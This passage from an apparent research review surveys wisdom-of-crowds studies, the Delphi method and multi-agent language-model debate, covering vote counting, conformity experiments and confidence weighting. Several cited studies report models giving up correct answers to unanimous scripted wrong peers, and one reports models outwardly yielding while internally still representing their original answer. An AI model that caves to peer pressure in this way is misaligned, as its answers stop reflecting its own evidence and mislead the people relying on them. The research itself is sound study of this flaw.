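| 150 | 120 |

The person who said 80 is a better centre than the person who was exactly right, because the group's mean is too high and 80 pulls it down further. The new mean averages 110 across the three possible centres, so choosing a centre at random brings no gain in the long run. Choosing a good centre was also hard in the experiment, because people's errors on one kind of question were almost uncorrelated with their errors on another (average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04).

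Lorenz and colleagues' groups were decentralised, since everyone saw the same information about all 12 members, so we would expect a modest improvement there too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the 2017 study, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement. It also cites a reanalysis by Madirolas and de Polavieja, who found that the more accurate Zurich students had revised less, as in the larger experiment.

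Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. They attribute this to the feedback. The arithmetic mean was far above most estimates, so seeing it led students to raise theirs, and the geometric mean happened to be too low to begin with. The results of the two experiments therefore differ less than their titles suggest. Both show a large loss of diversity and imply that individuals improved, and the remaining dispute is about a small change in the crowd's answer.

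### When a few estimates are wildly wrong

That upward drag shows how much the first estimates matter. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a centralised network can help if the first estimates include a few extreme ones.

In their model, the group's final answer is a weighted average of one randomly chosen person's estimate, with weight ω, and the mean of everyone's first estimates, with weight 1 − ω. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people say 60, 80, 90, 120 and 1,000, so their mean is 270. If ω is one third and the chosen person said 90, the group's answer becomes 90/3 + 2 × 270/3 = 210, which is closer to the truth. The answer also improves if the chosen person said 60, 80 or 120, and gets worse only if that person said 1,000, when it rises to about 513.

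A randomly chosen central person helps four times out of five here, because most people are closer to the truth than a mean inflated by one absurd estimate. Similarly, in Lorenz and colleagues' data, the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was closer to the truth than an individual's estimate in only 21.3% of cases. But counting how often the central person helps ignores the size of the errors. The five possible results still average 270, and the average squared error is higher than without the central person because the rare failure is so large. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of networks can change with the measure of error.

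They tested the idea on four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. For each question, they checked whether the first estimates looked more like a symmetric bell curve or a skewed distribution with a long tail of high values. Centralised influence did better on the skewed questions and worse on the others. However, they counted a group as centralised whenever its members had communicated, reasoning that some people always end up more influential than others. Even Becker and colleagues' evenly linked networks counted as centralised. The data therefore support the claim that communication helps more when some first estimates are extreme, but provide little evidence on whether a star-shaped network is better than an even one.

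If extreme values are the problem, taking the median is a simpler remedy than appointing a central person. In the example with five people, the median is 90, and anyone who has the first estimates can calculate it without further communication.

### Choosing between two answers

On many questions, people can't move partway toward each other's answers. Someone who thinks that Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain can only keep that answer or switch to another, such as Cuba. The group's answer changes only if the majority answer does.

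In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021), small groups answered 30 two-option questions, such as which of two lines was longer or which of two paintings was by Van Gogh. People answered one after another, either independently or after seeing how often earlier participants had chosen each option. The main analysis used the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 when they could see earlier answers. Individuals, however, gave more right answers when they could see earlier answers.

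In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier use three groups of three people to explain how communication can produce more right answers but fewer correct majorities. Without communication, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine answers and all three majorities are correct. With communication, two of the groups become unanimously right, but in the third a mistaken person speaks first and persuades one of the two who were right. Seven of the nine answers are now correct, but only two majorities are, because the groups that gained right answers already had correct majorities.

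In a second experiment with groups of up to 100, Frey and van de Rijt found that long sequences eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, although the theory of cascades predicts that such mistakes can last forever. The sequences presumably recovered because some participants kept trusting their own judgement. On difficult questions, sequences with a wrong majority showed no tendency to recover.

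Seeing earlier answers may help on questions that most people get wrong, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong when people vote independently. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on 9% of these questions when people answered independently and on 30% when they saw earlier answers. The effect didn't appear in online groups of 15, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

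The result is different if everyone answers before seeing anyone else's answer, as in multi-agent debate. Yang and Grenier report that in a 2022 experiment of this kind by Becker and colleagues, communication made majorities more accurate in groups that started out mostly right and less accurate in groups that started out mostly wrong. When everyone answers at once, a large part of the group has to be wrong to mislead the rest, whereas one mistaken first speaker can mislead everyone when people answer in turn.

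Yang and Grenier's model also suggests when a group can recover from a bad start. The probability that a person gives the right answer is

$$P = (1-w)\,I + w\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}$$

Here *I* is the probability of being right alone, *x* is the share of the group that currently gives the right answer, and *w* is the weight on what others think. The fraction exaggerates majorities. If 70% of the group choose an answer, the fraction is about 84%.

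Suppose people in a large group are right 60% of the time on their own, but only 30% happen to be right in the first round. If *w* is 0.5, the share of right answers rises to 38%, 43%, 49% and then 54%, so the majority is right after four revisions. If *w* is 0.75, the share falls to 27%, then 24%, and settles at about 19%, so the majority stays wrong however many rounds are added. The model assumes that people give their own judgement the same weight in every round, which may be optimistic for people who have just been outvoted.

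### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which grew out of military research and which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, lets forecasters share answers without the first or loudest speaker dominating. Experts first give their estimates separately, in an interview or on a questionnaire. A mediator then passes the estimates on to the other experts, usually without names, and everyone revises. The mediator can repeat the last two steps. Multi-agent debate has much the same structure, with a program as the mediator, but agents normally receive each other's reasoning as well as their answers.

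Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people judged simple facts after learning what others had answered. They followed the others considerably less when the exchange was anonymous than when they could see each other. But they still followed them to some extent, because other people's answers are also evidence.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory test of a Delphi-like procedure. Participants influenced each other substantially, even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to give a confident wrong answer. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted they were undecided, which they couldn't have done if they had been limited to choosing between two answers.

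The mediator also has to decide how to present the estimates. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people follow an average substantially more than a list of the individual estimates behind it. An average hides disagreement. In the Zurich experiment, students' estimates shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of the group's estimates, and this shift was larger when they saw the mean than when they saw all 12 estimates.

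Delphi panels have generally made better estimates than individuals working alone, but Becker calls the findings inconsistent. The feedback varied from study to study, and many studies compared people who revised their answers with people who answered only once. Part of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from answering a second time.

The same problem makes it hard to say whether a mediator should pass on reasons along with the numbers. Becker reports that in a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, written feedback was no better than independent estimates, while group discussion was significantly better. Discussion lets people give reasons, but it also lets them ask questions, notice hesitation and defer to whoever seems most competent, so the comparison can't show that the reasons made the difference. Isolating the effect of reasons would take two Delphi panels that receive the same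 estimates and revise equally often, with only one also reading the reasons.

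## What happens when language agents see only each other's answers?

An agent that learns only that its three peers answered "Cuba" can do little more than count those answers. Choi and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, which is based on this idea, predicts that agents who count each other's answers don't become more accurate on average.

### A model of agents that count

In the model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. For example, an agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one is right with probability 2/3. Each time an agent reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to its own count for that answer.

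Suppose this agent has three peers, and each is also right with probability 2/3.

| Peers that are right | How often this happens | New counts (right, wrong) | Agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5, 1 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4, 2 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3, 3 | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2, 4 | 2/6 |

The last column averages exactly 2/3 when each row is weighted by how often it occurs. The exchange may help or hurt the agent on a given question, but the agent's expected accuracy is the same afterwards as before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

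The result depends on a symmetry assumption. If the agent is right with probability *p*, its counts add up to *s*, and its *n* peers are right with average probability *q*, its expected chance of being right after the exchange is

$$\frac{sp+nq}{s+n}$$

This equals *p* only when *q* = *p*, that is, when the peers are on average exactly as reliable as the agent. Identical agents that all read the same answers meet this condition. With three peers that are right 90% of the time, the accuracy of the agent in the example would rise to 78%, but its better-informed peers would lose accuracy by listening to it.

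Exchanging answers can make a majority vote slightly less accurate even when each agent stays as accurate as before. For example, suppose three identical agents each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, then add all three agents' answers, including their own, to those counts. The majority of their first answers is right 74% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right two thirds of the time, but the majority is right only 72% of the time, because the same three answers have pushed all the agents in the same direction.

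The model leaves out reasons, so an agent adds 1 for a peer's answer whether it came from a lucky guess or a proof. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read, and shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if the critique favours right answers on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar drift by weighting answers by confidence, if confidence tracks correctness.

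### How debate compares with a vote

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents read each other's full responses, so the results don't isolate the effect of sharing only answers, but they do support the prediction that voting accounts for most of the gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0% over the seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 69.9% and the vote 72.4%. The vote beat every form of debate on five of the seven. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate and the vote were within about a percentage point of each other on all four tests. The clearest exception was on medical questions, where debate between agents with different professional roles scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

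Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting on grade-school word problems. Their disagreement with Choi and colleagues comes partly from how answers were scored. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier method of extracting final answers from the agents' text, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they made agents state the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

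They also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat, as a martingale predicts. That fits most of the benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, its accuracy was flat but began at 54%, whereas a single agent averaged 81%, which suggests that the largest change came with the first exchange. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also reports debates that depart from the martingale. The martingale model is better treated as a baseline than as a description of what agents do.

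Debate came closer to the vote when an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, or when it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Either change raised Qwen's two-round average from about 73% to 76%, just below the vote's 76.9%. When an experimenter who knew the solutions froze every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, five rounds of debate reached 83%. Exchanging answers can therefore help a lot if agents can tell which ones to keep.

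### When every peer disagrees

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested how well 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters can tell whether their peers are right. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that its peers all gave the same different answer. The experimenters scripted the peers' answer to be correct only if the model's first answer had been wrong. The questions came from MMLU; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering options.

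| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up for one wrong peer's answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Right answers given up for the answer of four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected after unanimous right peers | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers the model had kept when one wrong peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

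The same study compared five instructions meant to make models less conformist. With the strongest, an instruction to reflect, models kept 7.9 more of every 100 right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 fewer of every 100 corrections. Another of the five, written to avoid this trade-off, told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. With it, models kept 4.9 more right answers per 100 and accepted 10.7 fewer corrections per 100. On a graph of right answers kept against corrections accepted, all five instructions lay close to one downward-sloping line, which also passed near the result with no instruction.

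An agent that holds out against wrong peers also holds out against right ones, because both send the same kind of message. An instruction can change how much weight the agent gives to its own answer and to its peers' answer, but it doesn't identify which is right.

The instruction to reflect helps on MMLU only if the agent is right and its unanimous peers are wrong about twice as often as the agent is wrong and they are right (15.3/7.9 ≈ 1.9). Among equally capable agents that answer independently, the peers should be right more often than the lone agent when they disagree, because four agents rarely make the same mistake. The instruction makes more sense if the peers are much weaker than the agent, or if they all copied one source.

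### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that peers' answers mislead language models more easily than they correct them. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them only the answers of six scripted peers. In a mixed group used for comparison, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones with the mixed group, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with the mixed group, and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

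The size of that gap is partly due to the comparison group. Half of its members already gave the right answer, and no wrong answer had more than one supporter, so the group itself encouraged corrections and discouraged corruptions. Without the comparison, the rates are much closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, the difference is reversed on all three sets of questions. The four models in the smaller study also behaved very differently from each other. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%), while Gemma-2-9B rarely followed them in either case (18.4% and 5.0%). Whether errors spread more easily than corrections seems to depend on the model and the questions.

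A less disputable finding is that when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had first given a different wrong answer switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. These switches don't lower accuracy or count as corruptions, but they turn scattered errors, which a vote can often outweigh, into unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

Some changes have little to do with what the peers answered. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Experiments on conformity therefore need a control in which the peers express only uncertainty, just as experiments on debate need a reflection control.

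### Difficulty and reasoning

Agents follow their peers most on questions they find hard. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found that the less accurate the models were in a subject, the more often they adopted a wrong answer from unanimous peers (a correlation of −0.92). Model size made no measurable difference. Deferring on hard questions is partly sensible, because an agent's own answer may well be wrong. The models got only 9.4% of SimpleQA right on their own, so an agent that defers there is usually giving up a wrong answer.

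Newer and stronger models show a similar pattern. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a gap in each of ten sentences. They repeated every question 100 times to measure how far the peers' answers shifted each model's probabilities.

| Word chosen by ten peers | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
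|---|---|
| Another word the model itself had often written | 49 percentage points |
| A word it had not written, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| A word with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| A word with a very different meaning | 0 |

Several words could reasonably fill each gap, so these shifts are not errors. They show that the peers had most influence where the model was already undecided, and none where the peers' answer made little sense. Choi and colleagues' agents, by contrast, add 1 for any answer, even an absurd one. The effect of extra peers also levelled off, differing by less than 3 percentage points between five peers and ten.

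Reasoning before answering reduces conformity, but it helps agents both keep right answers and correct wrong ones only where they can work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects in MMLU into those that allow this, such as mathematics and physics, and those that mostly test recall. On the first kind, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of right answers that models kept from 70.7% to 77.9% and the share of wrong answers that they corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. No instruction had improved both. On the recall subjects, reasoning changed neither share much. On GPQA, models that reasoned again kept more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. GPQA questions can be worked out in principle, but these models got only 36.9% right, so their reasoning was often wrong too.

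The researchers divided the subjects into two kinds after noticing the pattern across datasets, which would normally weaken the result. But a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way using only the written criterion. The explanation is also plausible, because a calculation gives the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

In Qu and colleagues' smaller models, step-by-step reasoning reduced corruptions by unanimously wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made corrections rarer. This may be because the agent's initial reasoning stayed in the conversation, where it could support a wrong answer as well as a right one.

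### When the peers are described as the same model

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether it matters who the peers are supposed to be. They showed 12 open models answers from seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer, on nine sets of questions. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. They then put the model and its peers into groups.

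| Grouping | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Arbitrary colours, blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Ten of the 12 models showed the rise for peers of the same model family, but only the fall for peers of another family was statistically significant. The changes were far larger in a 1990 human experiment by Abrams and colleagues, from 32% without groups to 58% for people's own group and 8% for the other group.

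These preferences work against error correction. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the different models an agent discounts are the peers it could learn most from. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so they didn't measure how many corrections agents miss this way. When the models reasoned first, they adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time with unlabelled peers, and describing the peers as the same or another model family no longer made a significant difference. Leaving the labels out of the messages would be simpler than having the models reason first.

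A single ally that answers correctly doesn't reliably keep an agent from conforming to a wrong majority. In a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, one ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Hussain and Nielbo found a smaller drop in language models, from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU. Soffer and colleagues found no benefit when the ally and the majority belonged to the same group. When the majority came from the agent's own group and the ally from the other, adding the ally raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

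### Herding and runaway cascades

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the peers' answers. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that this exaggerates herding. It reworked an earlier experiment in which an agent read a tally of its peers' choices, replacing the tally with a round-table discussion among the agents. Herding became much weaker and in some configurations disappeared. But we can't tell whether this happened because the discussion was more realistic than the tally or because it also let agents hear each other's reasons.

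A better test of sharing only answers is to let the agents' real choices build up. The counting model predicts no change on average over many groups, but it also suggests that a single group might go wrong, drifting a long way if its first few answers happen to lean in one direction.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5. The test was adapted from the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Half of these groups also saw the most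 popular songs listed first.

Every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents had chosen independently. Groups of the same model also ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Stronger models were less susceptible to this influence, and so were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable from group to group as the people in the Music Lab. Three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people when songs were listed by popularity.

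People also recovered better than the language agents. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw popularity counts, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than choices in the first half. The language agents showed no consistent recovery, and when popular songs were listed first, the average change was close to zero. The agents might still have recovered over a longer run.

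The human benchmark is rough. People in the Music Lab listened to as many recordings as they liked and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. The limit of four also strengthened the cascades, since a song that nobody picks can't gain recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues allowed 12 picks, the effects shrank but didn't disappear. Choosing songs has no right answer, so the experiment shows that early choices can dominate later ones but doesn't measure how often agents would settle on a factual error.

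### Outvoted or convinced?

An agent may switch to the majority's answer without changing its mind. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for signs of this inside four open models, using questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain, which is never mentioned in the conversation, before it can answer Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the model began its second answer, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce.

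The test measured how much more often the original intermediate step was among the top 100 words than an unrelated step was. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 is the maximum. The test was also repeated with the agent's first answer hidden from the agent.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
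| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores are for agents that gave up their original answer under pressure from the others. In three of the models, these agents still represented a step towards the answer they had abandoned, and in all four they did so when the first answer was hidden. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening that step sometimes brought the original answer back, in up to 41% of cases for the smaller model. These agents seem to have yielded to the majority more than they were convinced by it.

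However, an agent can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid, and a low score doesn't prove that the agent was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a certain answer, the original step was almost unreadable in three of the models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. In every model, after one round of free debate, a vote on the answers the lens detected was slightly less accurate than a vote on the stated answers.

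An agent with weak evidence should often defer to several peers, but it is a mistake to then count its new answer as another independent vote. A program can avoid this by counting only each agent's first answer. Ni and Zou found that showing agents their own first answers also made three of the four models much less likely to give in to wrong peers, but they didn't test whether it made the models less open to correct ones.

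### When answers are enough

Answers alone are enough for a vote among agents that have not yet influenced each other. Choi and colleagues prove that with enough independent agents, the most common answer is almost certain to be right if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, even if it is right less than half the time. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Adding agents that tend to make the same mistakes changes the result little in either case.

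Exchanging bare answers can also help agents that can check them. An agent that has made a calculation error may find it after learning that its peers got a different result, as the gains from reasoning on mathematics and physics questions suggest. The disagreement gives the agent a reason to recheck its working, which helps it decide which answer is right.

On questions of recall, an agent usually has no such check. If the first answers are split between Spain and Cuba, another round of bare answers may produce agreement, but the agents will have learned nothing new about where Lozano-Pérez was born.

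## Does it help to say how confident one is?

A majority vote counts a guess as much as a near certainty. If two agents guess that Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain and a third is almost sure it was Cuba, the vote goes to Spain. Sharing confidences gives the group a reason to prefer the third agent's answer, if those confidences are reasonably well calibrated.

### How much each vote should count

Suppose several agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with a known probability *p*. As Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, the best rule gives each vote the weight

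$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. The fraction is the odds that the agent is right. Odds from independent sources multiply, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into a sum.

An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. An agent that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of only 0.41. If two of the weaker agents disagree with the stronger one, their combined weight is 0.81, so the group should follow the stronger agent. The odds in its favour are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so it will be right in 80% of these disagreements.

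The rule fails if the stated 90% is inaccurate. The table shows what happens when an agent reports 90% confidence and two agents that are right 60% of the time disagree with it.

| How often the confident agent is really right | How often it is right in these disagreements |
|---|---|
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the group discards a majority answer that would have been right 60% of the time. But following the confident agent still helps when it is badly overconfident, as long as it is actually right more than about 69% of the time.

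Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which answer the group chooses. If every agent's weight is twice what it should be, the group chooses the same answer but is far too sure of it. Overconfidence is more dangerous when some agents are more overconfident than others, because that can change the answer.

With two agents, the rule follows the more confident one, but with three, the other two can outvote the most confident agent. For example, an agent that is 80% confident has a weight of 1.39, while two that are each 70% confident have a combined weight of 1.69.

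The rule also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Meyen and colleagues give an example where this fails: several radiologists studying the same X-ray.

### Confidence in human groups

In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a slightly stronger pattern. When a pair disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability outperformed their better member, but pairs of very unequal ability did worse than their better member alone. Voting can't produce the gain in similar pairs, because a vote between two people who disagree is a tie.

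Bahrami and colleagues explained both results with a model in which people tell each other how confident they are. In that model, a pair does better than its stronger member alone only if the weaker member is at least about 40% as sensitive to the pattern. A poor observer can feel just as sure as a good one, so the pair can't tell from confidence alone whose judgment to trust.

Confidence can also mislead when most people share the same wrong answer. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat had people answer alone, then formed artificial pairs and took the answer of whichever member was more confident. This worked well on questions that most people get right but made answers worse on questions that most people get wrong, because the more confident member was then more likely to hold the popular wrong answer. If people are right only 30% of the time on such a question,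 the ideal weight for each vote is −0.85, so a vote should count against the answer it supports. But a group rarely knows in advance which questions most people will get wrong.

Meyen and colleagues tested the ideal rule against real discussions in seven groups of three students. The students watched red and blue disks flash on a screen and judged whether the colours came from a fair coin or one that gave red 60% of the time. Each member saw a different sequence from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. They first answered alone and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%, then agreed on a group answer and confidence.

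In one scenario, one member's disks supported the biased coin with 76% probability, while each of the other two members' disks supported the fair coin with 51%. A majority vote would choose the fair coin, but all the disks together support the biased coin with 75% probability. The ideal rule gives the same 75% using only the three members' confidence levels.

The confidence-weighting rule, applied to the students' individual answers, was as accurate as their group discussions, while a majority vote was less accurate. The groups weighted their members slightly more equally than the rule does and were less confident in the result. But the task suited confidence weighting, because earlier research had found that people are well calibrated on it, and in two of the four scenarios the evidence favoured the lone dissenter.

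### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model can state its confidence as a number in its reply, or a program can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Lin and Hooi (2025) compared the two methods in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*.

The token measure is the *n*th root of the product of the answer's token probabilities, where *n* is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

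This number measures how predictable the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. Even when a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, it may divide that probability between two wordings, such as "Cuba" and "the Republic of Cuba". *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) partly corrects for this by subtracting how likely the same answer is when the question is blank.

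A model can state how confident it is in the meaning of its answer, and this requires no access to the model's internal numbers. But models tend to state confidences that are too high, and the stated number need not reflect the process that produced the answer.

Both kinds usually need calibration, for which a designer needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones the agents will face. Lin and Hooi tried three methods:

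- Platt scaling converts a raw score *s* into the probability σ(*As* + *B*), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The designer chooses *A* and *B* to fit the known answers.
- Histogram binning sorts answers into groups with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores for possible tokens by a fitted number before turning them into probabilities. It works only for token probabilities.

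Different models need separate calibrations. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and another is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Calibration lowers the first model's confidence to 70%, below the second's. If the agents are copies of one model with the same calibration, Platt scaling normally preserves their order of confidence, so it can't correct a misleading order.

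### A test with logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tests whether agents do better when they see how confident the others are. The agents solve puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. They have to work out each character's role from statements such as "Violet and I have the same role".

Each agent first assigned a role to every character and stated its confidence. The agents then discussed one character at a time and revised their solutions. At the end they voted on each role, and a supervising model broke ties. The standard team had one model each of high, medium and low accuracy, and the models saw each other's reasoning but not each other's confidences. Wu and colleagues varied six factors and used data from 745 games to estimate how most of them affected the share of roles the team got right.

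| Factor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Three or four agents | Larger teams did better |
| Team composition | Copies of one model or different models | Strong models did best, and mixing them brought a modest further gain |
| Confidence | Hidden or visible | No significant effect |
| Order of discussion | Fixed or chosen by the agents | No significant effect |
| Length of debate | One or two passes through the characters | No significant effect |
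| Difficulty | Fewer or more characters | Teams did worse on larger puzzles |

The result for team size is hard to interpret, because the fourth agent was also the strongest. The teams' accuracy before debate was the best predictor of their accuracy afterwards.

Showing confidences raised the share of correct roles by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (coefficient 0.023, standard error 0.017). The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of almost 6, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

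The experiment's design also made it unlikely that sharing confidence would help. In the standard team, all three models had medium confidence on average, despite their very different accuracy, so their confidence was of little use in deciding which model to trust. In another team, the most accurate model had low confidence and the least accurate had medium confidence. And because the agents could always read each other's reasoning, the experiment measured what confidence adds to an answer with a rationale rather than to an answer alone.

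Agents that started a discussion in a wrong majority usually failed to correct their answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6% in the standard team. Some of these majorities may have been unanimous, in which case no other agent could have supplied the right answer. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

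The share of four-character puzzles that teams solved completely still rose from 17% to 69% with debate, and the share for eight-character puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. But Wu and colleagues had no reflection control, and their agents reconsidered the whole puzzle after each character, so much of the gain may have come from repeated attempts.

They also had another model grade the agents' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Agents that followed highly graded reasoning ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of the others were right less than 55% of the time. However, the grader knew the solution and its instructions favoured correct decisions, so part of this correlation comes from the grading method itself.

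### When visible confidence helps

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from adding a token-based measure of uncertainty to each message in debates among four copies of the same model. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.1 percentage points for the four models tested.

In one study, passing on only the more confident half of the messages raised one model's average accuracy by almost 4 points compared with ordinary debate, but lowered another's by more than 7. Filtering can remove a correct answer that an agent gave with low confidence. If the agents are copies of the same model with similar errors, the remaining messages may all repeat the same mistake.

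Lin and Hooi had better results with pairs of different models. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each agent gave a reason, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and Lin and Hooi instructed the agents to pay special attention to the confidences. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two pairs and four benchmarks.

| Confidence in the messages | Uncalibrated | Histogram binning | Platt scaling |
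|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 75.1% | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| Token probabilities | 74.4% | 75.1% | 76.0% |

Without confidences, the average was 72.7%. With temperature scaling, which applies only to token probabilities, it was 75.7%. Platt scaling brought the largest gain for both stated and token-based confidences, and the choice of calibration method mattered more than the choice between these two kinds of confidence.

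These averages slightly overstate what the agents gained from reading the confidence scores. When the two agents still disagreed at the end, Lin and Hooi took the more confident agent's answer, while in debates without confidence scores they chose at random. On MMLU with Llama, calibrated token probabilities raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3%. The agents' individual final answers improved by about 4 points on average, so taking the more confident agent's answer accounts for only about 1 of the 5 points.

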